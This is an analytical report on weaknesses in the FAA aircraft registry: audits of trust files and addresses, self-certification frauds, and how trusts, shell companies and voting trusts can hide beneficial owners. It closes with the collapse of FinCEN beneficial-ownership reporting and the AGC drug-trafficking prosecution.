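Renewal removes forgotten records, but it reveals little about whether the remaining ones are complete or accurate. Checking that requires opening the files or comparing them with outside data. The DOT Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG), which audits the Department of Transportation, including the FAA, drew a random sample of registry files for a 2013 report and reviewed the registry's computer systems for a 2019 report. For a 2020 report, GAO compared the registry's data with outside lists and investigated a small number of cases in depth.

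### A random sample of trust files

The 2013 audit began because members of Congress were worried about aviation safety and the security of the registry's data. The auditors drew a random sample of 68 aircraft from a list of 10,292 and tested each file against five key registration requirements, which the published report does not name. They judged 37 of the 68 files incomplete. At that rate, about 5,600 aircraft on the whole list, or 54 per cent, had incomplete files. The margin of error was 1,027 aircraft at 90 per cent confidence, so the true number was probably between 4,600 and 6,600.

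"Incomplete" meant a file lacked important information, such as who had put the aircraft into the trust or who was operating it. An incomplete file didn't necessarily mean anyone had broken a rule. The FAA required copies of the documents that set up a trust, but few that identified the person behind it, and it has never intended the registry to cover operators. The 54 per cent figure is therefore better evidence of how little the FAA asked for than of how many registrations were false or illegal.

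It is also unclear which aircraft the figure of 10,292 describes. The 2013 report applies it to trusts for foreigners, and the Senate Caucus on International Narcotics Control's *Criminal Exploitation of the Federal Aviation Administration Registry* (2024) repeats that description. But a follow-up memo, DOT OIG's *Management Advisory on Registration of Aircraft to U.S. Citizen Trustees* (2014), describes the figure simply as aircraft trust registrations.

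The memo's other numbers suggest that the list covered trusts of every kind. The auditors estimated that the five largest trustees held 3,283 aircraft for foreigners. If all 10,292 aircraft had been in foreigners' trusts, the other 3,582 trustees would have held about 7,000 of them. Yet GAO later counted only about 3,300 noncitizen trusts in the registry. The 54 per cent figure probably describes aircraft trusts in general, and nobody has published a separate figure for foreigners' trusts.

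For the follow-up, the auditors randomly sampled 77 of the 5,379 aircraft held by the five largest trustees. The trustees held 47 of these for foreigners. When the auditors asked who and where those owners were, the trustees could not tell them in 35 of the 47 cases, or 74 per cent. One trustee demanded a subpoena, and those that did answer took nearly two months. Under a policy the FAA adopted in June 2013, trustees were supposed to provide this information within 48 hours of a request.

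This is stronger evidence than the 54 per cent, because the auditors tested whether anyone could supply the missing information when asked. It covers only five trustees, though they held about half as many aircraft as the whole 2013 list. To illustrate the consequences, DOT OIG described an FAA inspector's investigation in January 2012 of a complaint that a Boeing 737 registered for a foreign trustor was breaking US rules. The trustor had leased the plane to a rental service that based it in the United Arab Emirates, and the trustor could not tell the inspector who was flying it.

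FAA policy required examiners to reject trusts with foreign beneficiaries if foreign law governed the trust, but the auditors found that examiners had accepted 10 trusts under foreign law in the sample of 68. The auditors estimated that about 1,500 aircraft on the list were held in such trusts. Some of the 10 were governed by the law of the Cayman Islands.

The DOT Office of Inspector General also searched the whole registry for duplicates. It found that 130 of 350,000 records shared a make, model and serial number with another record, which made it hard to tell who owned which aircraft. Such errors were rare, but a computer can find them easily, and the FAA was not looking for them. Department policy required a check of the data's integrity every six months. The FAA replied that it already had quality controls and that scheduled checks would not improve the data enough to be worth the cost,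 but the auditors disagreed.

### Names that a computer could not search

Vedder Price (2020), a law firm with an aviation practice, traces the next two examinations to news stories in 2017 and 2018 about misuse of US-registered aircraft. DOT OIG published the first in May 2019. The chairmen of the responsible House and Senate committees had asked how well the FAA was managing the registry, and the auditors looked at its plans for new computer systems and at public access to its records. They did not set out to test the records' accuracy, so their report gives no error rate.

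DOT OIG found that the systems were outdated and that the FAA had no detailed plan for replacing them, although Congress had set a deadline of October 2021. Anyone who needed up-to-the-minute information had to use a government computer in the registry's public documents room in Oklahoma City. Everybody else relied on online data that the FAA updated once a day. That delay could matter to a buyer who is about to pay for a jet and wants to know whether a rival claim arrived that morning.

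The system had not had a significant upgrade since 2008 and suffered intermittent outages. AIN (2019), an aviation news outlet, reported that this was the inspector general's fifth audit of the registry since December 2010 and that the results were basically the same each time.

GAO identified a more basic problem in how the FAA stored names. The FAA entered the registered owner's name and address in a searchable database, but it kept the names of trustors, beneficiaries, stockholders, directors and managers only in scanned documents. These scans are images, so a person can read the names in them but a computer cannot search for them.

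Suppose an investigator suspects that a woman owns several aircraft. A search of the database for her name would find any that she had registered in her own name, but not a jet that a bank held for her as trustee, even though the registry had a scan of the trust agreement naming her. To find the jet, the investigator would have to guess which files to open and read each one. The system displayed ancillary files one at a time, and staff could not trace an N-number from one file to another or link the files to the main database.

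This made sanctions harder to enforce. GAO found an aircraft registered to a company whose only stockholder was under US sanctions, but the FAA could not search its scanned records for other such companies. In April 2018, the FAA had begun tracking aircraft held through trusts with foreign trustors or through voting trusts, which give US citizens voting control of a company so that it counts as a US citizen. But it recorded both arrangements as a single category, so it could not analyse them separately.

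Since 2024 the FAA has stored these documents as searchable files, according to GAO's updates on its recommendations. An investigator can now search for "Maria Lopez", but can't tell from a text search alone whether she is the "M. Lopez" in another file. To make that link, the registry needs to give each person a common identifier across all its records. The FAA said in December 2025 that it had developed such an identifier, but it had not yet supplied evidence that the records were linked.

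### Checking addresses against postal data

GAO carried out its audit between November 2017 and March 2020. The FAA lets aircraft owners use a mail drop (a post office box or a rented box in a shop) or a registered agent (a person or firm authorised to receive legal documents for a company) as a mailing address, provided that they also give a physical address. To test addresses, GAO took the registry's 2018 data, replaced mail drops with physical addresses where the FAA had them, and compared the results with US Postal Service address data.

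| What GAO counted | Number | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Registrants' addresses with no match in the postal data | About 25,000 | 9% |
| Dealers' addresses with no match in the postal data | Just over 300 | 3% |
| Mail drops with no physical address | Over 2,000 | 1% |
| Uses of a registered agent's address | At least 4,080 | 1% |

An address that does not match may still be genuine. GAO looked more closely at seven aircraft records. Three owners had not given the physical address that the rules require: one had given the address of a UPS Store, and two had given the addresses of registered agents. Two other owners had given a physical address, but it was missing from the FAA's address file. Another had recently reported a new address that the FAA had not yet entered, which GAO did not count as a data-quality problem.

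The seventh record belonged to the company whose five aircraft stayed on the registry for 48 years after the FAA revoked their registrations. The FAA sent the removal notices to the company's original address, and they came back as undeliverable. Seven records are too few to generalise from, but in three of them the problem was in the registry's own data.

A match is also limited evidence, because it shows that an address exists but not that the owner can be found there. In the earlier example, A's address would still have matched after she sold her Cessna to B, and so would the address of somebody who had nothing to do with the aircraft. Although the 9 per cent is a sound estimate of how many addresses failed to match the postal data, it is a poor guide to how many owners the FAA could not reach.

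The count of registrations that list a registered agent's address also includes both proper and improper uses. One agent's address appeared on more than 3,220 registrations. Another's appeared on 965, of which about 300 involved a noncitizen trust, a voting trust or a likely shell company. But the second agent also works as a trustee, and a trustee that owns an aircraft may register it at its own business address.

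Such addresses cause trouble when the FAA needs to reach an owner urgently. An aircraft registered at an agent's address crashed off Panama in 2011. The FAA had written to the owner several times about the registration, but the agent had refused every letter.

### Five warning signs

GAO also wanted to show how the FAA could use its data to look for suspicious registrations. After interviewing FAA and law-enforcement officials, it chose five risk indicators and searched for them in registry data from 2010 to 2018 and in outside records.

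| Risk indicator | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| A registered agent's address | At least 4,080 registrations |
| A noncitizen trust or voting trust | About 6,800 registrations |
| An address in a country that the State Department associates with major drug production or money laundering | 251 registrations in money-laundering countries that also used a noncitizen or voting trust |
| An owner under US sanctions | 6 aircraft |
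| An accident or incident outside the United States | 303 cases |

More than 17,000 registrations out of about 300,000, or roughly 6 per cent, had at least one indicator. Over 15,000 had exactly one, about 2,000 had two, and 140 had three or more.

These totals imply at least 19,000 separate warning signs, but the category figures add up to only about 11,400. Double-counting can't explain the gap, because it would make the category figures too high. For listed countries, GAO reported only the registrations that also used a trust, so those without one may account for much of the gap. The published figures do not show why several thousand of the registrations were on the list.

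GAO stressed that a risk indicator is not proof of fraud. A French hotelier whose jet belongs to a Utah bank has a risk indicator because he uses a noncitizen trust, which is legal. A dentist who owns and flies her own Cessna would have one if she ran off a runway in the Bahamas.

GAO examined 20 of the flagged registrations in detail, giving priority to those that looked riskier. It generally confirmed the features that had triggered the flags, but found no further signs of risk except in the sanctions cases. This suggests that most flags have an innocent explanation, though a well-prepared false application might also show no further signs of risk. GAO said it could not estimate the extent of the risk across the registry from these 20 cases.

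Among the 6,800 or so registrations that used noncitizen or voting trusts, GAO linked two to people under US sanctions and four to an FAA revocation or suspension. Sixteen appeared to involve shell companies. The true numbers may be higher, because a search for sanctioned people can find only names stored as searchable data, and the FAA kept most of the relevant names as scanned images. An owner hidden behind several companies would probably not have shown up either.

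### Two frauds that passed examination

The FAA took applicants at their word, a practice GAO calls self-certification. FAA officials told GAO that they accept names and addresses as valid and do not try to detect intentional fraud when an application arrives. The FAA did not ask individuals for a date of birth or driver's licence, or companies for a tax number. It did not usually ask corporations claiming US citizenship to show that they had been legally formed. Limited liability companies (LLCs) had to send more paperwork, but one of the frauds GAO described happened despite this requirement.

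In one case, an applicant registered an aircraft to an LLC and named its two members in the supporting documents. One was a real man whose identity the applicant had stolen, and the other was "John Doe", the standard American placeholder for an unknown person. The FAA accepted both names, and the aircraft stayed on the registry for about a year.

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and FAA agents who assist the police discovered the fraud in 2017 while investigating aircraft that operated outside the United States. The agents contacted the real man, who told them that he had never owned an aircraft, belonged to the company or signed any registration papers. The FAA then revoked the registration. The registry's own procedures had not exposed the false names.

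In the second fraud, an aircraft broker whose business was failing sent the FAA applications and bills of sale for 22 aircraft he did not own, with the real owners' signatures forged. He sent them in 2010 and 2011. The FAA issued registration certificates, and he pledged the aircraft as security for a bank loan of about $3 million. The bank took more than a year to discover the fraud, and an FBI investigation then revealed its full extent. The broker pleaded guilty in 2013 to bank fraud and to making false statements to the bank and the FAA, and the court ordered him to repay about $2.4 million.

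The real owners told investigators that they had never sold their aircraft and had always kept possession of them. One could not fly his for two years because it was registered to the broker. Another spent thousands of dollars on lawyers to get his registration back. The broker held a dealer's certificate, which he renewed during the fraud.

Stopping these two frauds would have required different checks. Asking for proof of identity would probably have exposed "John Doe", and might have exposed the stolen name if the thief lacked the man's documents. It would not have stopped the broker, who applied under his own name or his company's and lied about the sale. Calling each registered owner to ask whether he had sold his aircraft would probably have ended the broker's scheme at the first application. The chain-of-title check did not help because the forged bills of sale left no gap in the chain.

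The two cases prove that false applications can succeed, but not that they often do. GAO chose its cases to illustrate weaknesses. It narrowed 66 relevant cases to 28 with enough detail to research further, then to six main case studies, including the broker's. This selection excluded undiscovered frauds and routine, honest registrations.

No audit has measured how often the registered owner is the wrong person. The 2013 sample was random, but it covered only trusts and tested whether information was in the file. GAO's address check covered the whole registry, but a valid address can belong to a false owner. To measure the rate, auditors would need to randomly sample all registrations and confirm each one with the seller, the supposed owner and, ideally, whoever has the aircraft. More recent accounts don't measure it either. GAO's April 2024 testimony to the Senate's drug caucus relied mainly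 on its 2020 report, whose registry data ended in 2018 apart from some trust records.

### The FAA's answer

FAA officials told GAO that the law directs them to register an aircraft that meets the eligibility requirements, but does not require them to verify the information in the application. They said they had authority to collect information for verification but lacked the tools and resources to use it.

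The legal point explains why examiners concentrate on whether the papers are in order. It is a weaker justification for not verifying them, because the FAA cannot be sure an applicant is eligible without knowing whether the application is true. GAO argued that agencies should verify the information that determines eligibility, and that preventing fraud usually costs less than pursuing it afterwards. It accepted that self-certification may suit the law-abiding majority. Neither agency knew how many applications were false, which partly determines how much checking would be worthwhile.

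In 1988 Congress told the FAA to require a driver's licence number from individual owners and a tax number from companies. The agency proposed such a rule in 1990 but withdrew it in 2005, arguing that collecting the numbers would burden owners and the government and that the police did not need them. Because registry records are public, the FAA would also have had to restrict access to them, which would have hurt the buyers and lenders who rely on them.

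Investigators gave GAO a different view of what they needed. FAA agents who work with the police said they struggled every day to identify people from names alone, especially common ones. A DEA official said he had been unable to identify the beneficial owners in two cases. The conflict with public access is also easier to resolve than in 2005, because the FAA intends its new computer system to show personal details to the police while hiding them from everyone else. According to GAO, the FAA has used an outside service to verify some applicants' information since December 2022, but in December 2025 it was still considering a rule to collect the extra details.

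## How trusts and companies keep the real owner out of the record

With proof of identity, the FAA would know who signed an application, but not who owns the aircraft when the applicant is a company or a trustee. A beneficial owner can stay out of the record without forging anything by having someone else hold the title.

GAO used interviews with FAA agents and other investigators to identify four structures that can hide a beneficial owner in this way: limited liability companies (LLCs), shell companies, noncitizen trusts, and US companies that use voting trusts. All four are lawful, and an owner can combine them.

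| Structure | Who holds title | Who has control on paper | Extra papers the FAA receives | Name the public sees online | Aircraft in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLC | The company | Its members or managers | Formation document, and a signed statement about members, managers and citizenship if the document omits them | The company | 54,549 |
| Shell company | The company | Its directors or managers | The LLC papers if it is an LLC; usually none if it is an ordinary US corporation | The company | About 2,300 |
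| Noncitizen trust | A US trustee | The trustee | Trust documents, and affidavits about foreign influence | The trustee | About 3,300 |
| Company using a voting trust | The company | US citizens who hold the votes in trust | Voting trust agreement, and an affidavit of independence from each voting trustee | The company | About 4,200 |

The counts overlap, because a shell company may also be an LLC or act as a trustee. GAO took the LLC figure directly from the registry and estimated the other three. Even with no overlap, the four structures would cover about 64,000 aircraft, or 22 per cent of the 2018 registry, and LLCs would make up most of that total.

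The LLC count doesn't reliably show how many owners are hiding. A dentist might register her Cessna to an LLC that bears her name and uses her practice's address, and anyone could still find her. GAO's list also leaves out ordinary US corporations, which by GAO's count held 22 per cent of registrations. The FAA doesn't normally ask corporations for documents about their shareholders, so it may know less about who owns a corporation than about who owns an LLC.

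### Companies and voting trusts

Some states let people form a limited liability company (LLC) without naming its owners, who are called members. The FAA does ask who the members are, but a member can be another LLC, in which case registry officials may refer the application to the agency's lawyers. The members may also change after registration. FAA agents told GAO that a company's secretary often signs the application, and that they need time to work out who owns the company.

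A shell company does little or no business. People may form one to raise money before starting operations, or to hold title to an aircraft. FAA officials described "stacked" ownership, in which shell companies own one another, so an investigator who traces the first company's owner finds another company, possibly in a different country. One FAA agent said that a company name that contains an aircraft's N-number can be a sign of a shell.

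A voting trust can help a foreign-owned US company meet the citizenship test for registering an aircraft. Suppose a Brazilian investor owns all the shares in a Florida company that wants to register a jet. The company fails the test because a foreigner controls its votes. The investor can transfer the voting rights to US citizens, who hold them in trust, and keep the economic value of the shares. The company must still pass the other parts of the test. The company holds title to the jet and appears in the public record, while the investor's name appears only in the trust agreement.

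FAA regulations have covered voting trusts since 1980. Each voting trustee must swear that they are a US citizen, and that they have never been a director, employee, lawyer or agent of any other party to the agreement and don't expect to become one. Trustees may not do business with the other parties or lend them money, and the agreement cannot let them vote through a proxy. These conditions would make trustees independent if everyone followed them, but the FAA relies on the trustee's affidavit. GAO warned that a voting trustee might work for the company, or for the intermediary who set it up.

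One intermediary can fill several positions at once. GAO described an attorney who formed companies through a registered-agent service, set up voting trusts for them, served as their director, and registered two aircraft in 2011 and 2013. In 2019 the Treasury sanctioned people associated with the companies over bribery and a scheme to exploit Venezuela's currency controls. The attorney had helped sell one aircraft about a month earlier, and resigned from the other aircraft's company when the Treasury announced the sanctions.

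### The 25 per cent limit on foreign power

Under the regulations, foreigners without permanent US residence may together hold no more than 25 per cent of the power to influence or limit the authority of a noncitizen trust's trustee, and no more than 25 per cent of the power to direct or remove the trustee. On a simple count of votes, a committee of five that can dismiss the trustee by majority vote could include one such foreigner, who would hold 20 per cent of the power, but not two, who would hold 40 per cent.

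The rule does not limit how much of a trust's benefit can go to foreigners. The French hotelier can be the only beneficiary of the trust that holds his jet, entitled to the jet's full value.

This difference arises because eligibility under US law depends on whether the legal owner, here the trustee, is a US citizen or resident. The limit on foreign power is presumably there to ensure that the trustee really acts as an owner instead of taking orders from abroad, and who receives the money doesn't settle that question. A cap on foreign benefit would also have discouraged foreign investment, because investors would have little reason to finance an aircraft if three-quarters of the benefit had to go to Americans. When the FAA revised its trust rules in 1979, one of its reasons was the growing activity of foreign investors in aircraft financing.

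The FAA checks the limit by having the trustee sign an affidavit that they are not aware of any reason, situation or relationship that would give foreigners more than 25 per cent of the power. This check is weak because a trustee who has asked few questions can sign honestly. GAO noted that layers of companies can conceal foreign control of a trust, even when its documents give 75 per cent of the control to a US trustee.

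Companies that fail the citizenship test must base and mainly use their aircraft in the United States. Trusts also let foreign owners avoid this requirement, because the trustee is a US citizen or resident, so the hotelier's jet can spend the whole year in Europe. The requirement comes from changes Congress made in 1977 and 1978 to stop the registry from becoming a "flag of convenience", which owners use for its advantages while operating elsewhere. GAO lists these advantages as a higher resale value, fewer airworthiness checks by foreign authorities, and freedom from some foreign taxes and fees.

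### A Swiss post office box and two illegible signatures

GAO examined the registry's documents for one aircraft. In 2010 a bank that offered trustee services set up a noncitizen trust and registered the aircraft. The trust agreement named a company in the British Virgin Islands as the trustor. That company's mailing address was a post office box in Switzerland, and its email address appeared to belong to another trust company.

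Two people had signed the agreement for the trustor. It identified them as directors of two other companies, apparently also intermediaries, but their signatures were illegible and their names weren't printed. An investigator with the complete file would have found the names of several companies but not the name of any person who owned the aircraft.

The beneficial owner, a wealthy foreign national, agreed in 2019 to forfeit the aircraft and other property to the Justice Department, which released some other frozen assets in return. Both sides agreed that the settlement was not a finding of guilt or wrongdoing. The case is therefore weak evidence of how criminals use trusts, but good evidence of how little the FAA's requirements revealed. GAO presented it as an example of intermediaries using methods the requirements allowed.

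The trustee in that chain was a bank, with an office and a regulator. In another case, the trustee was an apparent shell company, which GAO gave the pseudonym N003 Inc. An intermediary formed the company shortly before applying for registration, listed himself as its director, and gave its registered agent's address as the owner's address. The trustor was a foreign company, and GAO could not tell who owned it. GAO found no wrongdoing in this case either, and the arrangement was allowable. But if the FAA had written to the registered owner, the letter would have gone to the registered agent's office.

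The registered owner of the aircraft that crashed off Panama in 2011 was a US citizen whose address was that of a registered agent. Panamanian authorities had seized the aircraft in 2010 on allegations of drug trafficking, and a court gave it to the country's civil aviation authority. The authority registered it in Panama and painted a Panamanian number on it without first removing it from the US registry. When an FAA official pointed out the problem, the Panamanians put the N-number back.

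The agent refused letters first about deregistering the aircraft and later about its registration, which was due to expire. Panama kept flying the aircraft under its US registration for about a year, reportedly to maintain radar equipment, until it crashed and killed six people. The FAA had been unable to reach the owner while a foreign government operated an aircraft for which the United States was still responsible. GAO's account does not suggest that the refused letters caused the crash or that the owner's name was false.

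### Why lawful owners use these structures

Most people who use these structures probably have ordinary reasons. NBAA (2017) defended noncitizen trusts after they appeared in press coverage of the Paradise Papers, a leak of documents from the law firm Appleby. NBAA said major airlines and leasing companies had used such trusts for decades.

A trust lets a foreign leasing company keep an aircraft on the US registry when the aircraft moves to a customer abroad. Suppose an Irish company buys an airliner and leases it to an airline in Texas. The Irish company can't register the airliner in its own name. It could form a US subsidiary to register it, but the airliner would then have to do at least 60 per cent of its flying in US airspace, which it might not do if the next customer is in Chile. A US trustee can register the airliner and remain its registered owner through both leases. Without a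 trustee, the Irish company would have to move the airliner to another registry or turn down the second customer.

Some American companies need a trust too. A US company can cross the citizenship limit simply because its shares change hands, for example if foreigners hold 24 per cent of its votes in June and 26 per cent in July. GAO found that companies with complex and changing ownership may choose a noncitizen trust to stay eligible to register their aircraft. Foreign airlines and other companies can use voting trusts to do business in the United States.

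Owners also have reasons to want privacy, since anyone who finds their name in the registry can use flight tracking to follow their movements. AIN's *FAA Mulls Options for More-transparent Aircraft Registry* (2018) reports a speech that year in which the FAA lawyer A.L. Haizlip gave his personal view that the agency wanted as much transparency as possible but had to consider owners' privacy.

The appeal of US safety standards to foreign owners may benefit other people too, because an owner who registers in the United States agrees to maintain the aircraft to American rules. If the FAA abolished noncitizen trusts, some of those aircraft would presumably move to other registries, and the FAA would lose its authority over their maintenance. This argument is strongest where the FAA can find out who operates the aircraft. That authority was little help with the Boeing 737 in the United Arab Emirates,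 whose foreign trustor couldn't tell an inspector who was flying it.

Critics of the structures also rely heavily on individual scandals. Vedder Price's *Under Scrutiny* (2020) described the reported misconduct behind GAO's review as anecdotal, which is fair as a comment on frequency, since nobody knows what share of trusts conceal a crime. But a low count of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because a trust that successfully hides its beneficiary won't be counted.

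These are good reasons to let trusts and companies hold aircraft, but they don't require hiding the owner from the government. The Irish leasing company could use a trustee and still give the FAA its name and those of its main shareholders. The privacy argument is mostly against publishing names, and the FAA could collect them without putting them online. Industry representatives told GAO they worried about client privacy, but they were open to improvements in the FAA's technology.

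### Naming the owner on request or at registration

For decades, the FAA had trouble getting operating and maintenance information from the trustees of noncitizen trusts. It began reviewing its policy in 2011, held public meetings, and published a clarification on 18 June 2013 that took effect that September. In it, the FAA said that a trustee has the same responsibilities as any other aircraft owner, so a bank in Utah that serves as trustee can't answer an FAA inspector by saying that it only holds title for someone else.

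Under this notice, the FAA expects the trustee to answer questions about operators within five business days. The trustee must give the information on request, but it isn't added to the registry.

The FAA published the clarification nine days before the 2013 audit came out, after a review it had started two years earlier. *National Security Assessment* (Grassley, 2024), a minority report for the Senate's drug caucus, nevertheless describes the clarification as a response to the audit, which found 54 per cent of sampled trust files incomplete. According to the report, the clarification also let the FAA ask who the beneficial owner was. The Inspector General objected that this was not enough and urged the FAA to collect the beneficial owner's identity as part of registration.

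Requesting names from trustees as needed is a sensible way for the FAA to identify operators. A charter jet may have a new operator every month, so a name recorded at registration would soon be out of date. A trustee who keeps proper records can give the current one. The FAA also avoids collecting details about thousands of aircraft that nobody will ever investigate.

Beneficial owners generally change less often, and the Inspector General's case is much stronger for them. Asking a trustee for the beneficial owner's name works only if the trustee knows it, and DOT OIG's follow-up work found trustees who did not. If the FAA had required the names for registration, a trustee without them could not have registered the aircraft.

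Requests to trustees are also little help to an investigator who has a suspect's name and wants to find that person's aircraft. A text search of the trust files finds only the names that trustees have filed, so the investigator might have to ask every trustee in the country, and some of them might warn the suspect. With a searchable record of beneficial owners, the investigator could find the aircraft without contacting trustees, provided that applicants had told the truth.

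GAO agreed with the Inspector General in 2020. It recommended that the FAA record every person or entity that owns more than 25 per cent of an aircraft registered to a company that isn't publicly traded. Congress made this a requirement in 2024, and as of December 2025 the FAA was still considering a rule that includes it. Under this threshold, four partners who each own exactly 25 per cent would all go unrecorded.

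### The Boston Globe's "Secrets in the Sky"

Public pressure for such a record grew after September 2017, when the Boston Globe published "Secrets in the Sky", a two-part investigation by Jaimi Dowdell and Kelly Carr of its Spotlight team. The investigation found that one in six US aircraft was registered in a way that made its owner difficult to identify, according to CBS News' *Boston Globe Spotlight Team Uncovers Poor FAA Oversight, Licensees' Links To Terror*. A later Globe article, quoted in the forum thread *Trouble ahead for N-reg's on a Trust*, said that the owners of more than 50,000 planes had used tactics that can help hide their identities.

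The two figures agree, since a sixth of 300,000 is 50,000. They can't cover only trusts and shell companies. GAO's estimates for shell companies, noncitizen trusts and voting trusts in 2018 add up to fewer than 10,000 aircraft, and the registry held about 11,000 trusts of every kind. The Globe's total therefore probably included tens of thousands of LLCs. It is a plausible count of registrations that could hide an owner, but some of those owners, like the dentist, would be easy to find.

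AIN noted that the Globe's criticisms centred on its own inability to identify the people behind LLCs and owner trusts. This is a useful test of the registry, because journalists who spend months on an investigation have more time to find a name than an accident inspector or a foreign official who needs one quickly.

The Globe wrote that the owners it traced included drug dealers, corrupt politicians and people with links to terrorism, and that lax oversight had helped them register aircraft and conceal their identities, according to AIN's *Boston Globe Slams FAA Oversight of Private Aircraft* (2017). The articles also examined the title and trust companies that arrange registrations. These examples show that people with something to hide had used the registry, but not how many of the 50,000 registrations involved such people.

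AVweb's *Boston Globe Highlights Lack Of Scrutiny At FAA* described a pilot who had smuggled F-14 fighter parts to Iran, kept a pilot's licence after being convicted, and received the highest grade of pilot certificate shortly after leaving prison. The case is evidence about how the FAA vetted pilots, not about whether its aircraft records name the right owner.

Gilbert (2017), in *Boston Globe report blasts FAA oversight*, complained that the reporters had not contacted any general aviation association. The associations could have helped readers interpret the count by explaining why so many honest owners use LLCs and trusts. The omission doesn't make the count wrong, and GAO's later figures are consistent with it.

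### The Treasury file that could have filled the gap

Other federal records contain some of the information the registry lacks. Securities law makes publicly traded companies disclose shareholders who acquire more than 5 per cent of their shares, though investigators rarely have trouble finding out who owns a listed company. The FAA also collects personal details from pilots, but it hasn't used them to check aircraft applications, and pilots don't always own the aircraft they fly.

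The closest match was a new Treasury database. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that combats money laundering. Reuters' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026) defines a beneficial owner as anyone who holds at least 25 per cent of a business or exerts "substantial control" over it. The reports included names, dates of birth and addresses. Ryan notes that the requirement applied to many LLCs that own aircraft.

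An investigator with both records could have used the FAA's registry to trace an N-number to an LLC, and the Treasury's database to trace the LLC to a person. The FAA would not have needed to collect anything new. The companies supplied the information themselves, so some would have lied, but investigators would still have had a name to check.

The database had little time to prove useful before most companies were exempted. Reporting began on 1 January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Courts blocked the requirement for a time, and in March 2025 the Treasury said it would not enforce it against US citizens or domestic companies. Later that month, FinCEN's interim rule, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and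 Deadline Extension* (2025), exempted them, leaving only about 20,000 foreign companies that still had to report.

The exemption became permanent on 14 August 2026, when FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026) took effect. It applies to every company formed in the United States, whoever owns it. If the Brazilian investor forms a Delaware LLC to hold a jet, the LLC doesn't have to report him. Foreign companies registered to do business in a US state must still report their foreign owners, but not their American ones.

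The loss is greatest for LLCs and domestic shell companies. Noncitizen trusts would often have fallen outside the original reporting requirement anyway. A British Virgin Islands company like the one in GAO's chain had to report only if it had registered to do business in a state, and it could probably act as the trustor of an aircraft without registering.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the change relieved millions of law-abiding business owners of a burden without compromising national security. The filing requirement did burden millions of small firms with nothing to hide. But the security claim is harder to accept for aircraft, because investigators had told GAO that they struggled to find out who was behind the companies in the registry, and the rule removed a possible source of that information.

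FinCEN also said it would delete the information that US persons had already reported. On 27 October 2026 the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the rule. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) states that the rule exempts 99.9 per cent of businesses, which is consistent with a fall from 32 million businesses to 20,000. It also warns that the deleted records might include evidence of unsolved crimes. The states have asked the court to stop the deletion while the case proceeds, but Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reported that it was unclear whether FinCEN had already started deleting records.

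Banks still hold some of the same information. Since May 2018 they have had to identify anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of a company that opens an account, along with one person who controls it. A bank that acts as a trustee may therefore know who is behind a foreign trustor, even if the FAA doesn't. Most other intermediaries have no such duty, though several told GAO that they check their clients voluntarily. The Treasury left the banks' duty in place in August 2026, but Bisanz and colleagues point out that the law requires FinCEN to revise the rule behind it too.

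## Criminal cases in which traffickers used US-registered aircraft

The fullest public account of how criminals have used trusts and shell companies comes from the prosecution of Debra Mercer-Erwin. She owned Aircraft Guaranty Corporation (AGC), the trustee for more than 1,000 aircraft with foreign owners. In 2023, a federal jury in Texas convicted her of conspiring to traffic cocaine. Witnesses at her trial included a drug pilot, a member of the Sinaloa cartel, and military officers from Guatemala and Colombia.

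### More than 1,000 aircraft in a town with no airport

In February 2019 the Dallas television station WFAA reported that AGC had registered more than 1,000 aircraft in Onalaska, an East Texas town of about 3,000 people with no airport. According to *Broken Trust*, WFAA's later account of the affair, two post office boxes there had more aircraft registered to them than Seattle or New York City.

AGC's office was once in Onalaska. Mercer-Erwin bought the company in 2014 and moved its operations to Oklahoma City, where she also owned Wright Brothers Aircraft Title. That firm held buyers' money during aircraft sales and handled AGC's filings with the FAA. Because AGC was the registered owner as trustee, the FAA's records did not identify the real owners, but the reporters had reason to ask who they were because so many aircraft were registered at two post office boxes.

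Mercer-Erwin told WFAA in 2019 that AGC collected its clients' passports and addresses, asked where they would keep their aircraft, and stayed in touch with them afterwards. She said it would be "very difficult for a criminal" to use such a trust, and asked why one would want to hand over so much personal information.

WFAA found reasons to doubt this. Two AGC aircraft appeared in the court records of a 2012 drug-smuggling investigation. In 2008, an AGC aircraft flown by a twice-convicted drug smuggler crashed into a house in Caracas, killing seven people, and the company never identified the real owner. A lawyer for some of the families of people killed in a 2013 helicopter crash in Mexico said he had never found out who was responsible for that aircraft. These cases all predate Mercer-Erwin's purchase of AGC, so they are better evidence about the company than about her. But the DEA seized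 another AGC aircraft in 2016, when she owned the company. The real owner, a Mexican national whom prosecutors did not charge, paid more than half a million dollars to get it back.

WFAA identifies AGC as one of the major trustees in the Inspector General's 2013 audit of the registry, six years before the broadcast.

### The investigation and the trial

In April 2019 the government demanded information from Mercer-Erwin on all AGC aircraft operating overseas. Under the FAA's 2013 policy, a trustee should be able to provide this within days. Federal officials say that AGC had not tracked its aircraft as the law requires, and the prosecutor Ernest Gonzalez later told WFAA that it had not vetted its clients at all. This is a serious problem for a system that relies on asking trustees for names, because the trustee may be the person with the most to hide.

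WFAA says that its broadcast led to the federal investigation, and Gonzalez called the station's work instrumental in focusing prosecutors. Trial testimony described in the IRS's *Oklahoma City woman sentenced for federal drug trafficking, money laundering* (2024) pointed to a different origin, which was that investigators had noticed irregular aircraft filings while numerous AGC aircraft were being found with cocaine on board. Both accounts could be true if the broadcast drew attention to a company that investigators had already come across. In neither account did the registry's own checks prompt the investigation, though its records proved useful once people had a reason to examine them.

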